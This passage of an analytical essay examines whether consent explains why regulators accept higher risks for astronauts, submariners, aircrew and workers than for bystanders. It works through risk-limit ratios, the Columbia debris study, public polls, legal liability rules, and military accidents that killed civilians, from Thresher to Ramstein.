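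NASA has used very different figures for other missions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces guidelines that NASA had just issued for new spacecraft. For a mission beyond Earth orbit, a 0.99 probability of survival, or a 1 in 100 risk of death, might be acceptable. For a reusable craft making 100 or more flights in low orbit, NASA expected something like 0.9999, or a risk of 1 in 10,000. Consent may make the higher risk permissible, but it does not explain the hundredfold difference, since both crews would be equally willing volunteers. NASA attributed the difference to the missions' technical difficulties and levels of exposure.

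### Workplaces and radiation

Limits for ordinary workers are much closer to those for the public. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive says that no large group of workers should face more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of death per year for much of their working lives, though it leaves room for exceptional groups. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in society's wider interest. Employers normally have to reduce risks further where that is reasonably practicable.

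The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, recommends limiting workers to 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years. (The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose weighted for its effect on health.) The limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year. US regulations allow workers 50 millisieverts a year.

| Limit | Workers or crew | Public | Ratio |
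|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, individual risk per launch (neighboring personnel) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |
| FAA, expected casualties per launch (neighboring personnel) | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 2 |
| Health and Safety Executive, risk of death per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| International radiation limits, millisieverts per year | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| US radiation limits, millisieverts per year | 50 | 1 | 50 |
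| NASA's crew requirement against the FAA's individual limit | 1 in 270 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,700 |

The last row compares the requirements of two agencies, and the crew's figure covers a whole mission.

### Two ways to work out the ratio

The ratio of 3,700 compares the risk to one astronaut with the limit for one bystander. The collective ratio, which compares the whole crew with the whole public, is much smaller, at about 150. Four crew members who each face a 1-in-270 risk have 4/270, or about 0.015, expected losses between them, while the limit for the public is 0.0001.

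The two ratios, 3,700 and 150, differ by a factor of about 25 because the spacecraft carries only four people, while it would take 100 bystanders at the FAA's maximum individual risk to reach its collective limit (100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001). One hundred divided by four is 25.

Most bystanders face a risk far below the individual limit. If a launch exactly at the collective limit spread its risk evenly over a million people, each would have a 1-in-10-billion chance of injury, and an astronaut's risk would be 37 million times greater.

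Both ratios are inexact comparisons because NASA's figure covers a whole mission, including months at the space station, while the FAA's limits cover launch and re-entry separately. Adding the launch and re-entry limits together halves the collective ratio to about 75.

The public's limit counts serious injuries as well as deaths. In a simplified model of the Columbia accident, about 75% of casualties on the ground would have died. At that rate, 0.0001 casualties would mean 0.000075 deaths, and the ratio would rise from 150 to about 200, assuming that losing the spacecraft kills everyone on board.

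The choice of crew figure matters more than either adjustment. With NASA's 2003 figure for reusable craft in low orbit, the individual ratio is 100 and the collective ratio is 4. With its figure for missions beyond Earth orbit, the ratios are 10,000 and 400. So 3,700 is not the rate at which American institutions discount a volunteer's life, and it does not confirm Starr's 1,000.

### Pay, training and the cost of protection

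Much of the gap may exist because crews are more expensive to protect than the public. An operator can protect bystanders by launching over the ocean or closing a beach, but the crew has to ride the rocket. NASA might value an astronaut's life as much as a bystander's and still accept a far greater risk to the astronaut, because reducing that risk further would mean building a much better spacecraft.

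In limiting the public's risk from spaceflight, the government has tried to keep it close to the risk that people on the ground already face from aircraft, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Someone living within a fifth of a mile of a busy American airport has, on average, about a one-in-a-million chance each year of being killed on the ground by a plane crash. Regulators could set a limit this way without considering what a crew had agreed to.

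Ordinary workers differ from the public in more ways than having consented to the risk. They receive wages, training and information about the danger, and an employer can monitor their health. Someone living beside the plant usually gets none of this. Radiation workers are also adults exposed during working hours, while the public includes children, who are more sensitive to radiation and may be near its source all day. Any of these differences could justify a limit for workers ten or twenty times higher than the public's.

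Some groups have only some of these characteristics. Neighboring operations personnel chose to work at a launch site, but they don't work on the launch in question. Their risk limit could be higher than the public's because they are paid, because they know the site, or because it would be expensive to send them home whenever another operator launches a rocket.

Spaceflight participants are a better test of whether people must be paid before the rules allow them to take more risk. They receive no wage, and many pay for the trip, yet the law sets no numerical limit on their risk. Informed written consent is apparently enough, though it is hard to say how much the consent matters, because Congress also wanted to help a young industry.

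Once a radiation worker declares a pregnancy, the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends keeping the additional dose to the unborn child to about 1 millisievert for the remaining months, which is the public's yearly limit. The mother's job, training and consent don't entitle her employer to expose the child, who cannot choose, to the dose allowed for workers. This fits well with the explanation that workers are allowed more risk because they consent to it, although a fetus is also more vulnerable to radiation than its mother.

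### The people under Columbia

For decades, the shuttle program gave bystanders much less attention than these rules would suggest. When Columbia broke up over Texas in February 2003, debris fell on roads, fields and an office roof. Searchers recovered about 84,000 pieces, weighing 38% as much as the empty orbiter. Nobody on the ground was hurt, which many people called a miracle.

The board investigating the accident hired the engineering firm ACTA to find out whether it was. ACTA's engineers reconstructed how the fragments fell and combined this with census data, assuming that about 18 percent of people were outdoors that Saturday morning. From the results, the board reported a 9 to 24 percent chance that the debris would seriously injure at least one person, so the lack of injuries was likely but not certain.

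ACTA's full study, *Determination of Debris Risk to the Public Due to the Columbia Breakup*, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board published two months later (2003), gives somewhat higher figures. The chance of at least one casualty was 13% if searchers had found everything that reached the ground and 30% if the whole orbiter had survived the fall, which the engineers considered very unlikely. The same debris falling over Houston would have had an 89% to 98% chance of causing at least one casualty. Columbia's path that morning had crossed Sacramento and Albuquerque.

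The Air Force routinely calculated the danger that shuttle launches posed to people on the ground. The board found no record that NASA had assessed the public risk from re-entry before the accident, even though shuttles had been returning from orbit since 1981. The FAA's limits did not apply because the government ran the flights itself.

A rough calculation suggests what such an assessment might have found. Suppose each re-entry had a 1-in-100 chance of ending like Columbia's. The engineers Feynman cited gave about that figure for losing a shuttle at any stage, so it is probably too high for re-entry alone. If the shuttle broke up, the most exposed person on the ground had a 7.6-in-100,000 chance of becoming a casualty, so that person's risk before re-entry would have been about 0.8 in a million, just within today's individual limit. But the expected number of casualties from a breakup was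 at least 0.14. That is at least 0.0014 per re-entry, or 14 times today's collective limit. To meet that limit on Columbia's path, the chance of a breakup would have had to be below about 1 in 1,400. An earlier or later breakup would have exposed different people.

The board urged NASA to adopt a policy on how much public risk was acceptable during launch and re-entry, to plan how to reduce the danger from the shuttle, and to study the debris to estimate the risk realistically. It also thought that NASA should be legally responsible for public safety in every phase of a flight. The board listed this advice among its observations, separately from its formal recommendations. ACTA pointed out that landing in the middle of the night would reduce the risk, since almost everyone would be indoors. After the accident, NASA began adopting rules like those of other agencies.

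### From planning to politics

All these limits apply to decisions made before anyone is hurt. They are reasonable evidence that regulators think bystanders deserve more protection than workers, but not that a government will punish a program more severely for killing a bystander. A legislature may forgive a program that breached a strict limit, or close one that met every limit. The Columbia accident doesn't show whether bystander deaths bring harsher punishment, because its debris hit no one on the ground and the shuttle's long stoppage followed the deaths of its crew.

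The limits might still affect what happens after an accident, even if the public cares equally about both kinds of victim. A bystander's death gives the FAA reason to ask whether the operator's risk estimate was wrong, and the operator needs that estimate to keep flying. The death would not prove the estimate wrong, because a vehicle whose launches meet the collective limit can still injure someone on its first flight. A participant's death breaches no numerical limit, because none covers participants.

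## Did programs carry on because the dead were astronauts, submariners and aircrew?

After a crew dies, officials have to decide whether to fly or dive again, and they usually praise the dead while defending the decision. Such praise is consistent with two explanations for why a program continued. The victims' consent may have made their deaths tolerable, so that the public or the legislature would have stopped the program if they had not chosen the danger. Or the government may have already decided to continue for strategic or political reasons, and cited the victims' choice to justify itself.

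If consent made the deaths tolerable, we would expect the people who could end a program to mention it when they argue about whether to continue, and to respond more harshly when some of the dead were not professionals. If leaders merely invoked consent, we would expect it to appear in eulogies but hardly at all in hearings and reports.

| Accident | Deaths | Stop | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
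| Challenger, 1986 | 7 | 32 months | New booster joints; no more private citizens or commercial satellites |
| Columbia, 2003 | 7 | Almost 30 months | Inspection and repair in orbit; a date for retiring the shuttle |
| USS Thresher, 1963 | 129 | Depth limits, but no general stop | The SUBSAFE certification program |
| USS Scorpion, 1968 | 99 | No general stop | Little that anyone can trace to the loss |
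| F-104 in West Germany, from 1961 | 116 pilots | A temporary grounding in 1966 | Better training, maintenance and ejection seats |
| SpaceShipTwo, 2014 | 1 | 41 months until the next powered flight | A device to prevent the same pilot error |
| Titan, 2023 | 5 | Permanent | The operator closed |

### Two shuttle losses

On the evening of the Challenger accident, before anyone knew why the shuttle had broken up, President Ronald Reagan promised more flights, with "more volunteers, more civilians, more teachers in space". A presidential commission later found that engineers at the company that made the boosters had opposed launching in such cold weather, and the crew had not heard about their objections. Reagan may have expected the public to accept the deaths because the astronauts were volunteers, but he made his promise before finding out what they had known about the danger.

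The response to Columbia was much the same. Five days after the accident, Vice President Dick Cheney told mourners at the National Cathedral that the crew's greatest memorial would be a vibrant space program. At the same service, Brigadier General Charles Baldwin described grieving families who said exploration must go on. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *A Look Ahead* (2003) opens its discussion of the future with both remarks.

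In its opening statement, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the seven astronauts had "believed that the risk was worth the reward". This is a clear appeal to consent, but the board made it in a tribute. In discussing whether and how the shuttle should fly again, the board argued from engineering, management and the country's need to get people into orbit. It issued its recommendations "with the resolve to continue human space flight", treating continuation as a premise, which fits the second claim better than the first.

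Strategic need also explains only part of why the shuttle program continued. The board found that for three decades no president had given NASA a compelling mission that required people in space. Apollo had served core Cold War interests, but since then the agency had had to win support from many different groups. The government could have managed without the shuttle but kept it. One reason was that the half-built International Space Station needed the shuttle to carry up its remaining parts. Another was that the United States had no other spacecraft that could carry a crew. Public tolerance of astronauts' deaths may have been a third.

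Despite that tolerance, NASA had to ground the shuttle after the accidents and redesign the parts that had failed. When Discovery returned to space in July 2005, its fuel tank shed foam, the same kind of fault that had destroyed Columbia, and NASA suspended flights for most of another year. Each accident had destroyed a quarter of NASA's orbiters, so the long groundings protected the remaining orbiters as well as their crews.

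The government decided to retire the shuttle less than a year after Columbia, its second fatal accident. The board had wanted NASA to recertify the whole vehicle before operating it beyond 2010. In January 2004, President George W. Bush announced that the shuttle would retire once the space station was complete, and it last flew in July 2011. The orbiters were aging and expensive, so the accident was not the only cause. But the timing of the decision makes it harder to count the shuttle as a program that carried on despite its crews' deaths.

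### What the polls measured

Most Americans wanted the shuttle program to continue after both Challenger and Columbia. The day after Columbia broke up, 82% of respondents told Gallup that the United States should continue the crewed shuttle program, and 15% disagreed. Gallup's *Americans Want Space Shuttle Program to Go On* (2003) compares this with 80% in March 1986, after Challenger. The 2003 poll reached only 462 people in a single day, but other surveys found similar support. Lawrence Journal-World's *Polls show public support for shuttle* reported a CNN-Time poll in which 71% thought the program was worth the risk to the astronauts.

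Support had been nearly as high when no astronauts had died recently. CBS News found that 72% thought the shuttle worth continuing in August 1999, and 75% just after Columbia. Support then fell to 59% in the summer of 2005, without another fatal accident. By then the shuttle had spent more than two years on the ground and its foam problem had returned. The question's mention of the costs and risks of space exploration does not explain the drop, because CBS had asked the same question in 2003, according to Gallup (2005).

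Opinions of NASA followed a similar course. The day after the Columbia accident, 82% of respondents rated its work excellent or good, though Gallup had asked them to look "beyond the tragedy". By September 2003, shortly after the investigation board published its criticisms, the figure had fallen to 50%. The share with a great deal of confidence that NASA could prevent such accidents fell from 38% after the accident to 20% in June 2005. The astronauts were just as willing in 2005 as in 2003, but NASA seemed less competent. Perceived competence also mattered to the people Krebs and his colleagues asked about soldiers.

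A poll from August 2003 came closer to measuring how many deaths people would accept. Gallup reported that most respondents found the risk to astronauts' lives acceptable given the program's goals. According to SpaceDaily, 43% would accept one accident in 100 flights, 32% would accept one in 50, and 17% said that no deadly accident was acceptable. The shuttle had lost two crews in 113 flights, or one in about 57. If each respondent gave only one answer, as the percentages suggest, 60% had set a limit that the shuttle had already exceeded. Yet only a small minority wanted to cut spending on it. People do not seem to apply the limits they give pollsters very strictly, at least when the victims are astronauts.

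None of these polls asked about an accident with other victims, such as someone in Texas hit by Columbia's debris.

### The teacher aboard Challenger

The Challenger and Columbia accidents allow a rough test. Challenger's crew included Christa McAuliffe, a teacher NASA had picked from more than 11,000 applicants to show that ordinary people could fly, and Columbia carried nobody like her. If the public forgave the shuttle's failures because the victims were professionals, support for the program should have fallen more after Challenger than after Columbia.

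A difference between the responses to Challenger and Columbia is hard to find. Support for continuing was almost the same after both accidents, and the shuttle was grounded only about two months longer after Challenger. In 1986, 63% of Americans said they were deeply upset, compared with 58% in 2003, but the polls were too small for a five-point difference to mean much. The public did not turn against flights like McAuliffe's either. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported a Gallup poll in which 69% said that civilians should take part in future missions.

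NASA was more cautious than the public. It shelved its plan to fly a journalist, and Barbara Morgan, McAuliffe's backup, did not reach space until 2007, after NASA had trained her as a full-time astronaut. The program survived, but NASA stopped flying private citizens who had other jobs. The consent explanation predicts roughly this when a user dies. Another explanation is that NASA's decision, like Reagan's in 1986 to take most commercial satellites off the shuttle, was part of a retreat from the idea that spaceflight was routine, and a teacher's flight made good publicity only while people believed that idea.

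The test is also weak because McAuliffe was one of seven crew members and had volunteered eagerly, so she was much more like an astronaut than a person under the flight path.

### Thresher

For submarines, strategic need is much more obvious. The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, about 200 miles off the northeastern United States, with 112 naval personnel and 17 civilians aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's account of the probable cause:

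1. A joint in a seawater pipe failed and water flooded the engine room.
2. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion.
3. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably formed in the air pipes and blocked them.
4. The submarine grew too heavy to rise and sank until the pressure crushed it.

Nobody is certain of this. Some experts think the loss of propulsion came first, according to *Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster upon Submarine Safety and Deep-Submergence Capabilities* (Callaghan, 1987), a history thesis based partly on interviews with officers and officials of the time.

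The Cuban Missile Crisis had ended less than six months before Thresher sank. The Soviet Union was building submarines quickly, and Thresher was the first of a new American class meant to hunt them. The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive but kept sending them to sea. It also kept the basic design of the class, which a court of inquiry judged good.

In public, officials spoke more of sacrifice and service than of consent. President Kennedy praised "these men of the sea" and compared them with forefathers who had advanced the country's frontiers, according to Realtime1960s' *JFK Hails Lost Men of the Thresher*. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said the families might take comfort in knowing that their men had died serving their country. A U.S. Navy text comes closer to the idea of accepted risk, describing the deaths as part of a tribute that the sea demands from those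 who dare to venture on it. Forty years later, a House resolution in the Congressional Record (2003) spoke of the crew's "last full measure of devotion". One could say nearly all of this about a conscript, since officials can praise a sacrifice that the victim never agreed to make.

The admiral in charge of the Navy, George Anderson, made a more specific claim two days after the loss. His statement, in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Thresher (SSN-593)*, said that there had been no hint of concern among the officers, crew or civilians about whether the ship was seaworthy. That may have been true, but it would be poor evidence of informed consent, because the men lacked some important information:

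- During Thresher's last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of about 3,000 brazed pipe joints with ultrasound, and 14% were below standard. At that rate, more than 400 joints in the submarine were substandard. The yard ended the tests early, according to Thresher's first commander, because finishing them would have delayed her return to sea. A copy of the results was aboard when she sank, but the Navy did not know whether her captain had seen it.
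- The court of inquiry found that greater depths left crews less time to control flooding, and that this was "not well recognized". The Naval Submarine League quotes the finding.
- Running the main coolant pumps slowly was safer during deep-dive tests, since it used less electricity and was more reliable. The submarine force learned this only after Thresher was gone, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

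Submariners knew that deep diving was dangerous, but one captain told Callaghan that they had not fully accepted the danger as real until Thresher sank.

### What Congress asked about

The congressional hearings help separate the two claims better than the eulogies do. In three sessions in 1963 and 1964, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy questioned the Navy about pipe joints, missing X-rays of welds, and ballast tanks that nobody had fully tested. Callaghan's account of the hearings contains no sign that anyone excused these failures because submariners had volunteered. A senior admiral conceded that the Navy had moved "too fast and too far" in developing the submarines' fighting abilities and that safety had not kept pace.

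The account also does not suggest that Congress considered giving up nuclear submarines. Congress questioned how much fighting ability the Navy should trade for safety. Smaller ballast tanks, for instance, had made the submarine faster and quieter but harder to bring up in an emergency. In the traditional military view, as Callaghan describes it, crews need protection because a submarine cannot operate itself, and it makes no sense to give up fighting ability merely to save more lives. On that view, a crew's consent hardly matters, since the mission already determines how much danger is acceptable.

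Concern for the crews changed this. Callaghan argues that the public and the government forced the Navy to accept wider safety margins than it would have chosen. Hyman Rickover, the admiral who ran the nuclear propulsion program, used the hearings to show that his quality standards were stricter than those of the rival office that built the rest of the submarine. He gained a great deal of power as a result, so some of those who talked about the crew's safety had other interests too.

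The reforms were expensive. The Navy created SUBSAFE in June 1963, less than two months after the loss, to make sure that each submarine could keep its hull watertight and surface in an emergency. Inspectors must see written proof of how workers made, installed and tested each critical part before a submarine may operate without restrictions. Every deep-diving submarine went into a shipyard for checks and a new emergency system for blowing the ballast tanks, which disrupted the force's normal routine. Callaghan thinks the Navy had to review nearly everything because nobody could identify the exact cause. If he is right, this uncertainty helped make the reforms so large, separately from any view about the victims.

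The presence of 17 civilians among the dead seems to have made little difference to whether the program continued. Thirteen worked for the shipyard and four represented the contractors Sperry and Raytheon. They had chosen to work on submarines, but going to sea in them was not their career. Officials mourned them together with the sailors, and the memorial service leaflet honored "gallant men, military and civilian". The case is no stronger a test of consent than McAuliffe's, because the civilians knew the submarine and its dangers better than almost anyone.

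The Navy handled the danger to the public separately from the crew's deaths. USNI News' *Newly Declassified Report Shows How Rickover Worked to Explain Radiation Risk* (2022) reports that Rickover assured Congress and the public that the wreck's reactor could not explode or seriously contaminate the sea. Bowdoin College's *Rickover's Testimony* recounts that when the court of inquiry asked him about radiation, he first spoke about the dead, many of whom his group had selected and trained. Praising the crew's commitment was not enough, because the public needed an assurance that it was in no danger at all.

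### Scorpion and the earlier losses

Five years later, in May 1968, USS Scorpion sank in the Atlantic with 99 men aboard. She was sailing under a depth limit and had no SUBSAFE certification, because the Navy had postponed the full overhaul needed for it. Sullivan testified that the evidence pointed to a cause SUBSAFE would not have prevented, but he was defending the program, and experts still disagree about why Scorpion sank. The Navy had kept her in service uncertified for years because it wanted her at sea. Her crew had volunteered for submarines, but sailors don't choose which submarine they serve on or when it is overhauled.

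The record of submarine losses counts against any explanation that relies only on who died. Sullivan counted sixteen American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, one every three years on average. Submariners were volunteers throughout, and the service survived every loss. Accidents before Thresher led to better rescue equipment but no system for certifying the whole fleet. Since the victims were the same kind of people, something else must explain why Thresher led to such a large reform. Possible explanations include the number of dead, the cost of the submarine, the novelty of nuclear power, and Rickover's influence.

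Since 1963 the Navy has lost only one submarine, Scorpion, which was not certified. But by the mid-1980s, reviewers found that shipyards were growing complacent and treating safety standards as goals rather than requirements. According to Sullivan, the loss of Challenger and its crew of seven added impetus to the review. Deaths in another program therefore helped lead the Navy to take its own safety more seriously, even though it had not lost another submarine.

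### The Starfighter

West Germany's experience with the F-104 Starfighter, which newspapers called the widow-maker, is the best evidence that volunteers' deaths can cause a political scandal. The American company Lockheed designed it as a fast interceptor for good weather. West Germany bought 916 and also used them for low-level attack in poor weather, a role that in wartime would have included carrying American nuclear bombs. It lost 292 of them, almost a third, and 116 pilots died, eight of them Americans. The losses spanned about three decades but were worst in the mid-1960s, when about two dozen aircraft crashed in a single year.

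The pilots were volunteers in an armed force that also used conscripts, and few jobs were more obviously dangerous. The opposition in parliament still attacked the defense minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, and critics asked why his predecessor, Franz Josef Strauss, had chosen the aircraft. The head of the air force, Werner Panitzki, lost his post in 1966 after calling the purchase political. Later allegations that Lockheed had paid Strauss's party, which he denied and nobody proved, revived the affair. Politicians argued over whether Strauss had bought the wrong aircraft and whether the air force could maintain it, and the fact that the pilots had volunteered didn't settle either question.

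Panitzki's successor, Johannes Steinhoff, grounded the fleet until he was satisfied that the worst problems were under control. He improved training and maintenance, and the air force fitted a better ejection seat. The accident rate fell, but pilots continued to die, including von Hassel's son in 1970.

The F-104 stayed in West German service until the late 1980s. West Germany had built its air force around the aircraft and could not replace hundreds of them quickly, and its role in NATO's nuclear plans depended on them. These reasons are enough to explain why the aircraft stayed in service. If the pilots' consent to the risk had made their deaths tolerable, they should have caused less of a scandal.

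The air force did end one activity in which only aircrew had died. In June 1962, four Starfighters crashed together while practicing formation aerobatics, killing all four pilots, and the air force gave up its jet display teams. The display pilots had accepted more danger than most, but their flying had no military value that could outweigh four deaths. Aircrew had also died in the flying that the air force continued, but it needed that flying and could do without the displays.

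### Who could sue

The law may also help programs survive crew deaths by limiting what the government has to pay for them. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court ruled that members of the US armed forces cannot sue the government for injuries that "arise out of or are in the course of activity incident to service". Their families cannot sue over their deaths either, so the Navy faced no lawsuits from the families of Thresher's sailors. Federal compensation law also limits what civilian government employees can claim, but it did not cover the four contractors' representatives aboard.

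Lawsuits also let families demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Without lawsuits, an armed service has more control over what the public learns. The Navy kept most of the Thresher inquiry's records secret for more than half a century and began releasing them in 2020, after a retired submarine captain sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act.

In *Feres*, the Court gave three reasons why soldiers cannot sue: no private employer has a comparable relationship with its workers, Congress already provided compensation, and a soldier's rights should not depend on the local law of a place where he had no choice about being stationed. The Court did not rest the rule on soldiers having accepted the risk, and its third reason relies on their lack of choice. One of the three cases concerned a soldier killed in a barracks fire, and the other two concerned mistakes by army surgeons,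 one of whom left a towel inside a patient. People rarely have these dangers in mind when they say that a soldier volunteered. The rule also applies to conscripts.

Manufacturers have a separate defense. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but drowned in the aircraft. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions hold:

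- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The contractor warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court declined to extend *Feres* to contractors, partly because *Feres* covers only members of the armed forces. It based the contractors' defense instead on the government's freedom to choose military designs, including how much safety to trade for performance. The defense can therefore also defeat a claim by a bystander. If a fighter crashes and destroys a farmer's house, the farmer may sue the government but the pilot's widow cannot, and both may lose against the manufacturer. The difference in liability between crews and the public is therefore smaller than it would be under *Feres* alone.

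The same rules applied to shuttle crews. A federal court held that *Feres* barred a claim against the government by the family of Challenger's pilot, Michael Smith, because he was a naval officer on active duty. The government and the booster's manufacturer settled with several of the other families. Smith and McAuliffe, a civilian, had taken the same risk on the same flight, but their families' legal rights differed because of his military status, not because of how freely he had chosen to fly.

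### Titan and SpaceShipTwo

Private operators have no navy or parliament to keep their programs going, so the victims' consent might matter more to whether those programs survive. On 31 October 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up over California during a test flight. The copilot, Michael Alsbury, died, and the pilot parachuted to safety with serious injuries. Investigators concluded that Alsbury had unlocked the movable tail too early, and that the company testing the craft had not protected it against a single human error. Virgin Galactic was already building a second spacecraft and fitted it with a device to prevent the same mistake. The new craft flew under power in April 2018, reached space that December, and carried its first commercial customers on 29 June 2023.

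Eleven days before that flight, the submersible Titan imploded on its way down to the wreck of the Titanic. All five people aboard died, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who ran the operator, OceanGate. The passengers had signed waivers that repeatedly mentioned death. OceanGate suspended all operations within weeks and never resumed them.

The OceanGate passengers who died had accepted the risk in writing, much as Virgin Galactic's customers had to, yet the company still closed. This counts against the consent explanation, even though the test pilot's program continued after his death, which fits it.

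Titan's passengers may not have understood the risks they were accepting. Rush had refused to have an independent body certify the carbon-fiber hull, and OceanGate had fired an employee who raised concerns about its safety. The US Coast Guard concluded in 2025 that the deaths were preventable and blamed the company's design, maintenance and treatment of people who warned about the danger. A waiver does little to reassure the public or a court when the company that wrote it ignored such warnings.

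OceanGate might have closed even if its passengers had fully understood the risk. It had lost its founder and its only vessel able to reach the Titanic, and it faced investigations and possible lawsuits. Virgin Galactic had a wealthy backer, hundreds of customers waiting, and a specific error it could correct. Swapping the victims would probably not have reversed the outcomes. If Titan had imploded on a test dive with only Rush and another employee aboard, no customers would have died, but OceanGate would still have lost its founder and the submersible, and nobody would have trusted the hull design.

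## What changed when military aircraft and submarines killed bystanders?

Armed forces that had lost hundreds of their own people in accidents sometimes killed bystanders too. If the consent explanation is right, they should have faced stricter limits after killing bystanders than after losing crews.

### Ramstein

On 28 August 1988, about 300,000 people came to an air show at Ramstein, an American base in West Germany. The Italian air force's display team was flying a figure in which two groups of jets trace a heart and a single aircraft flies through it toward the crowd. The solo pilot arrived too early and too low and hit another jet, which struck a third. Within seven seconds, his burning aircraft cartwheeled into the spectators. Three pilots and 67 people on the ground died, and 346 spectators suffered serious injuries.

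West Germany suspended aerobatics at military shows within two days of the Ramstein crash, while officials were still giving death tolls between 42 and 46, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Suspends Aerobatics at Military Shows*. In December the government told parliament that its air force could not perform aerobatics at shows and that nobody performed them in the country any more. Its reply, *Anzahl von Flugtagen unter Beteiligung der Bundeswehr, ausländischer Luftstreitkräfte und Kunstflug* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1988), also lists the shows that German military aircraft had attended. The air force has ten entries for September and October 1987, five of them abroad. Its last entry for 1988 is Ramstein, on 28 August, where it had 14 Tornado strike aircraft. The lists include aircraft that were only displayed on the ground, so the air force seems to have withdrawn from shows altogether.

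The German parliament's defense committee spent a year investigating the Ramstein crash. Its report, *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Verteidigungsausschusses als 1. Untersuchungsausschuß* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1989), also covers Nörvenich, a German base where officers let their own air show continue that day and went ahead with the party afterward. Prosecutors also investigated Ramstein, but nobody stood trial.

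The ban on aerobatics was not permanent. The current federal and state rules, *Gemeinsame Grundsätze des Bundes und der Länder zur Genehmigung von öffentlichen Veranstaltungen* (2025), allow air shows if organizers respect minimum heights, maximum speeds and minimum distances from spectators.

Most of the people killed at Ramstein were spectators, who count as users rather than bystanders. Five years earlier, in May 1983, a Canadian Starfighter taking part in an air show at the Rhein-Main base near Frankfurt crashed on a nearby highway and killed six bystanders. The shows continued, and a German Starfighter was among the aircraft at a Rhein-Main show in June 1987, according to the Deutscher Bundestag list. The six bystanders' deaths therefore changed much less than the 67 deaths at Ramstein, and the number of dead explains this difference better than whether the victims had consented to the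 risk.

### Remscheid

On 8 December 1988, when the aerobatics ban was already in force, two American A-10 attack jets ran into bad weather on a low-level training flight. One pilot lost his bearings and crashed into an apartment building in Remscheid. He and six other people died, and 50 were injured.

West Germany and its allies stopped low-level training over the country until the new year. In 1990 the government raised the normal minimum height for combat jets to about 300 meters. It is hard to say how much the Remscheid crash contributed to that change. Residents had complained about the noise of low flying for years, and by 1990 the Cold War was ending, so the air forces had less need to practice flying under Soviet radar.

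The damage came to about 13 million marks. The US Air Force paid three quarters and West Germany the rest. Some residents suspected that the jet had carried depleted uranium ammunition, which the American military denied, and 120 residents and rescue workers reported skin diseases. The A-10 stayed in service and flew in the Gulf War two years later.

### Cavalese

On 3 February 1998, a US Marine Corps EA-6B Prowler, an electronic warfare jet, cut the cable of an aerial lift near the Italian ski resort of Cavalese. The cabin fell more than 80 meters, killing all 20 people in it. The jet's four Marines landed safely at their base.

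Italy had already banned military flights below 2,000 feet in the region when the Prowler hit the cable at about 360 feet. Investigators found an unopened copy of the Italian directive in the cockpit. Some Italian politicians called for a complete ban on low-level training, but the crew was already breaking the existing height limit, so a new one would not have stopped them. The two governments agreed in April 1999 on closer Italian control of American low-level flights.

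President Clinton apologized, and within five weeks a Marine Corps investigation with Italian participation found the American side fully at fault. It recommended disciplining the commanders as well as the crew. Italian prosecutors wanted to try the Marines, but NATO treaties gave that right to American military courts. In March 1999 a military jury acquitted the pilot, Richard Ashby, of manslaughter, and prosecutors dropped the same charges against his navigator, Joseph Schweitzer. Both men were later dismissed from the Marine Corps for destroying a videotape of the flight, and Ashby also spent four and a half months in prison for it. The Marines kept flying the Prowler until 2019.

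### The Ehime Maru

On 9 February 2001, the submarine USS Greeneville was off Hawaii, demonstrating an emergency surfacing to 16 civilian guests. The maneuver makes the submarine shoot upward, using the emergency system the Navy fitted as part of the SUBSAFE reforms after Thresher sank. Greeneville came up under the Ehime Maru, a training ship from a Japanese fisheries high school, and sank it within ten minutes. Nine of the 35 people aboard the ship died: four students, two teachers and three crew members.

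A Navy court of inquiry found that the commander, Scott Waddle, had hurried his search for ships on the surface. An admiral reprimanded him instead of sending him to a court-martial, and he retired that autumn with his pension. The Navy later paid about $11.5 million to the school's prefecture and about $16.5 million to survivors and the families of the dead.

Some of the guests had been sitting at the controls under supervision. Within weeks, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld stopped visitors from operating military equipment where this might increase the danger. The Navy continued to take guests to sea, and Greeneville is still in service. The Navy also kept the emergency surfacing system because crews need it to survive flooding.

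### The Miyamori school

On 30 June 1959 an American F-100 fighter caught fire over Okinawa, which the United States had governed since the Second World War. The pilot ejected and lived. His aircraft hit houses and the Miyamori elementary school in the town of Ishikawa, killing 17 people, 11 of them pupils, and injuring 210. Another victim died years later from their injuries.

The American authorities paid compensation, but there seems to have been no trial. There is also no clear sign of a lasting limit on flights from Kadena, the aircraft's base. In December 1961 another American jet crashed into houses in nearby Gushikawa and killed two residents. The F-100 remained in American service until the 1970s.

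The table includes the 1952 crash at Farnborough in England, which reverses the usual pattern.

| Accident | Dead | Response within a year | Trials and compensation | Lasting limits | Aircraft or submarine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farnborough, 1952 | 29 spectators, 2 crew | Aircraft grounded, then modified | Inquest attached no blame to the pilot | More distance between displays and crowds | Entered naval service in 1959 |
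| Miyamori school, 1959 | 17 on the ground, 1 more later | Flying continued | No known trial; compensation | None evident | Stayed in service |
| Ramstein, 1988 | 67 on the ground, 3 pilots | Ban on aerobatics; parliamentary inquiry | No trial; compensation | Rules on distance, height and speed | Stayed in service |
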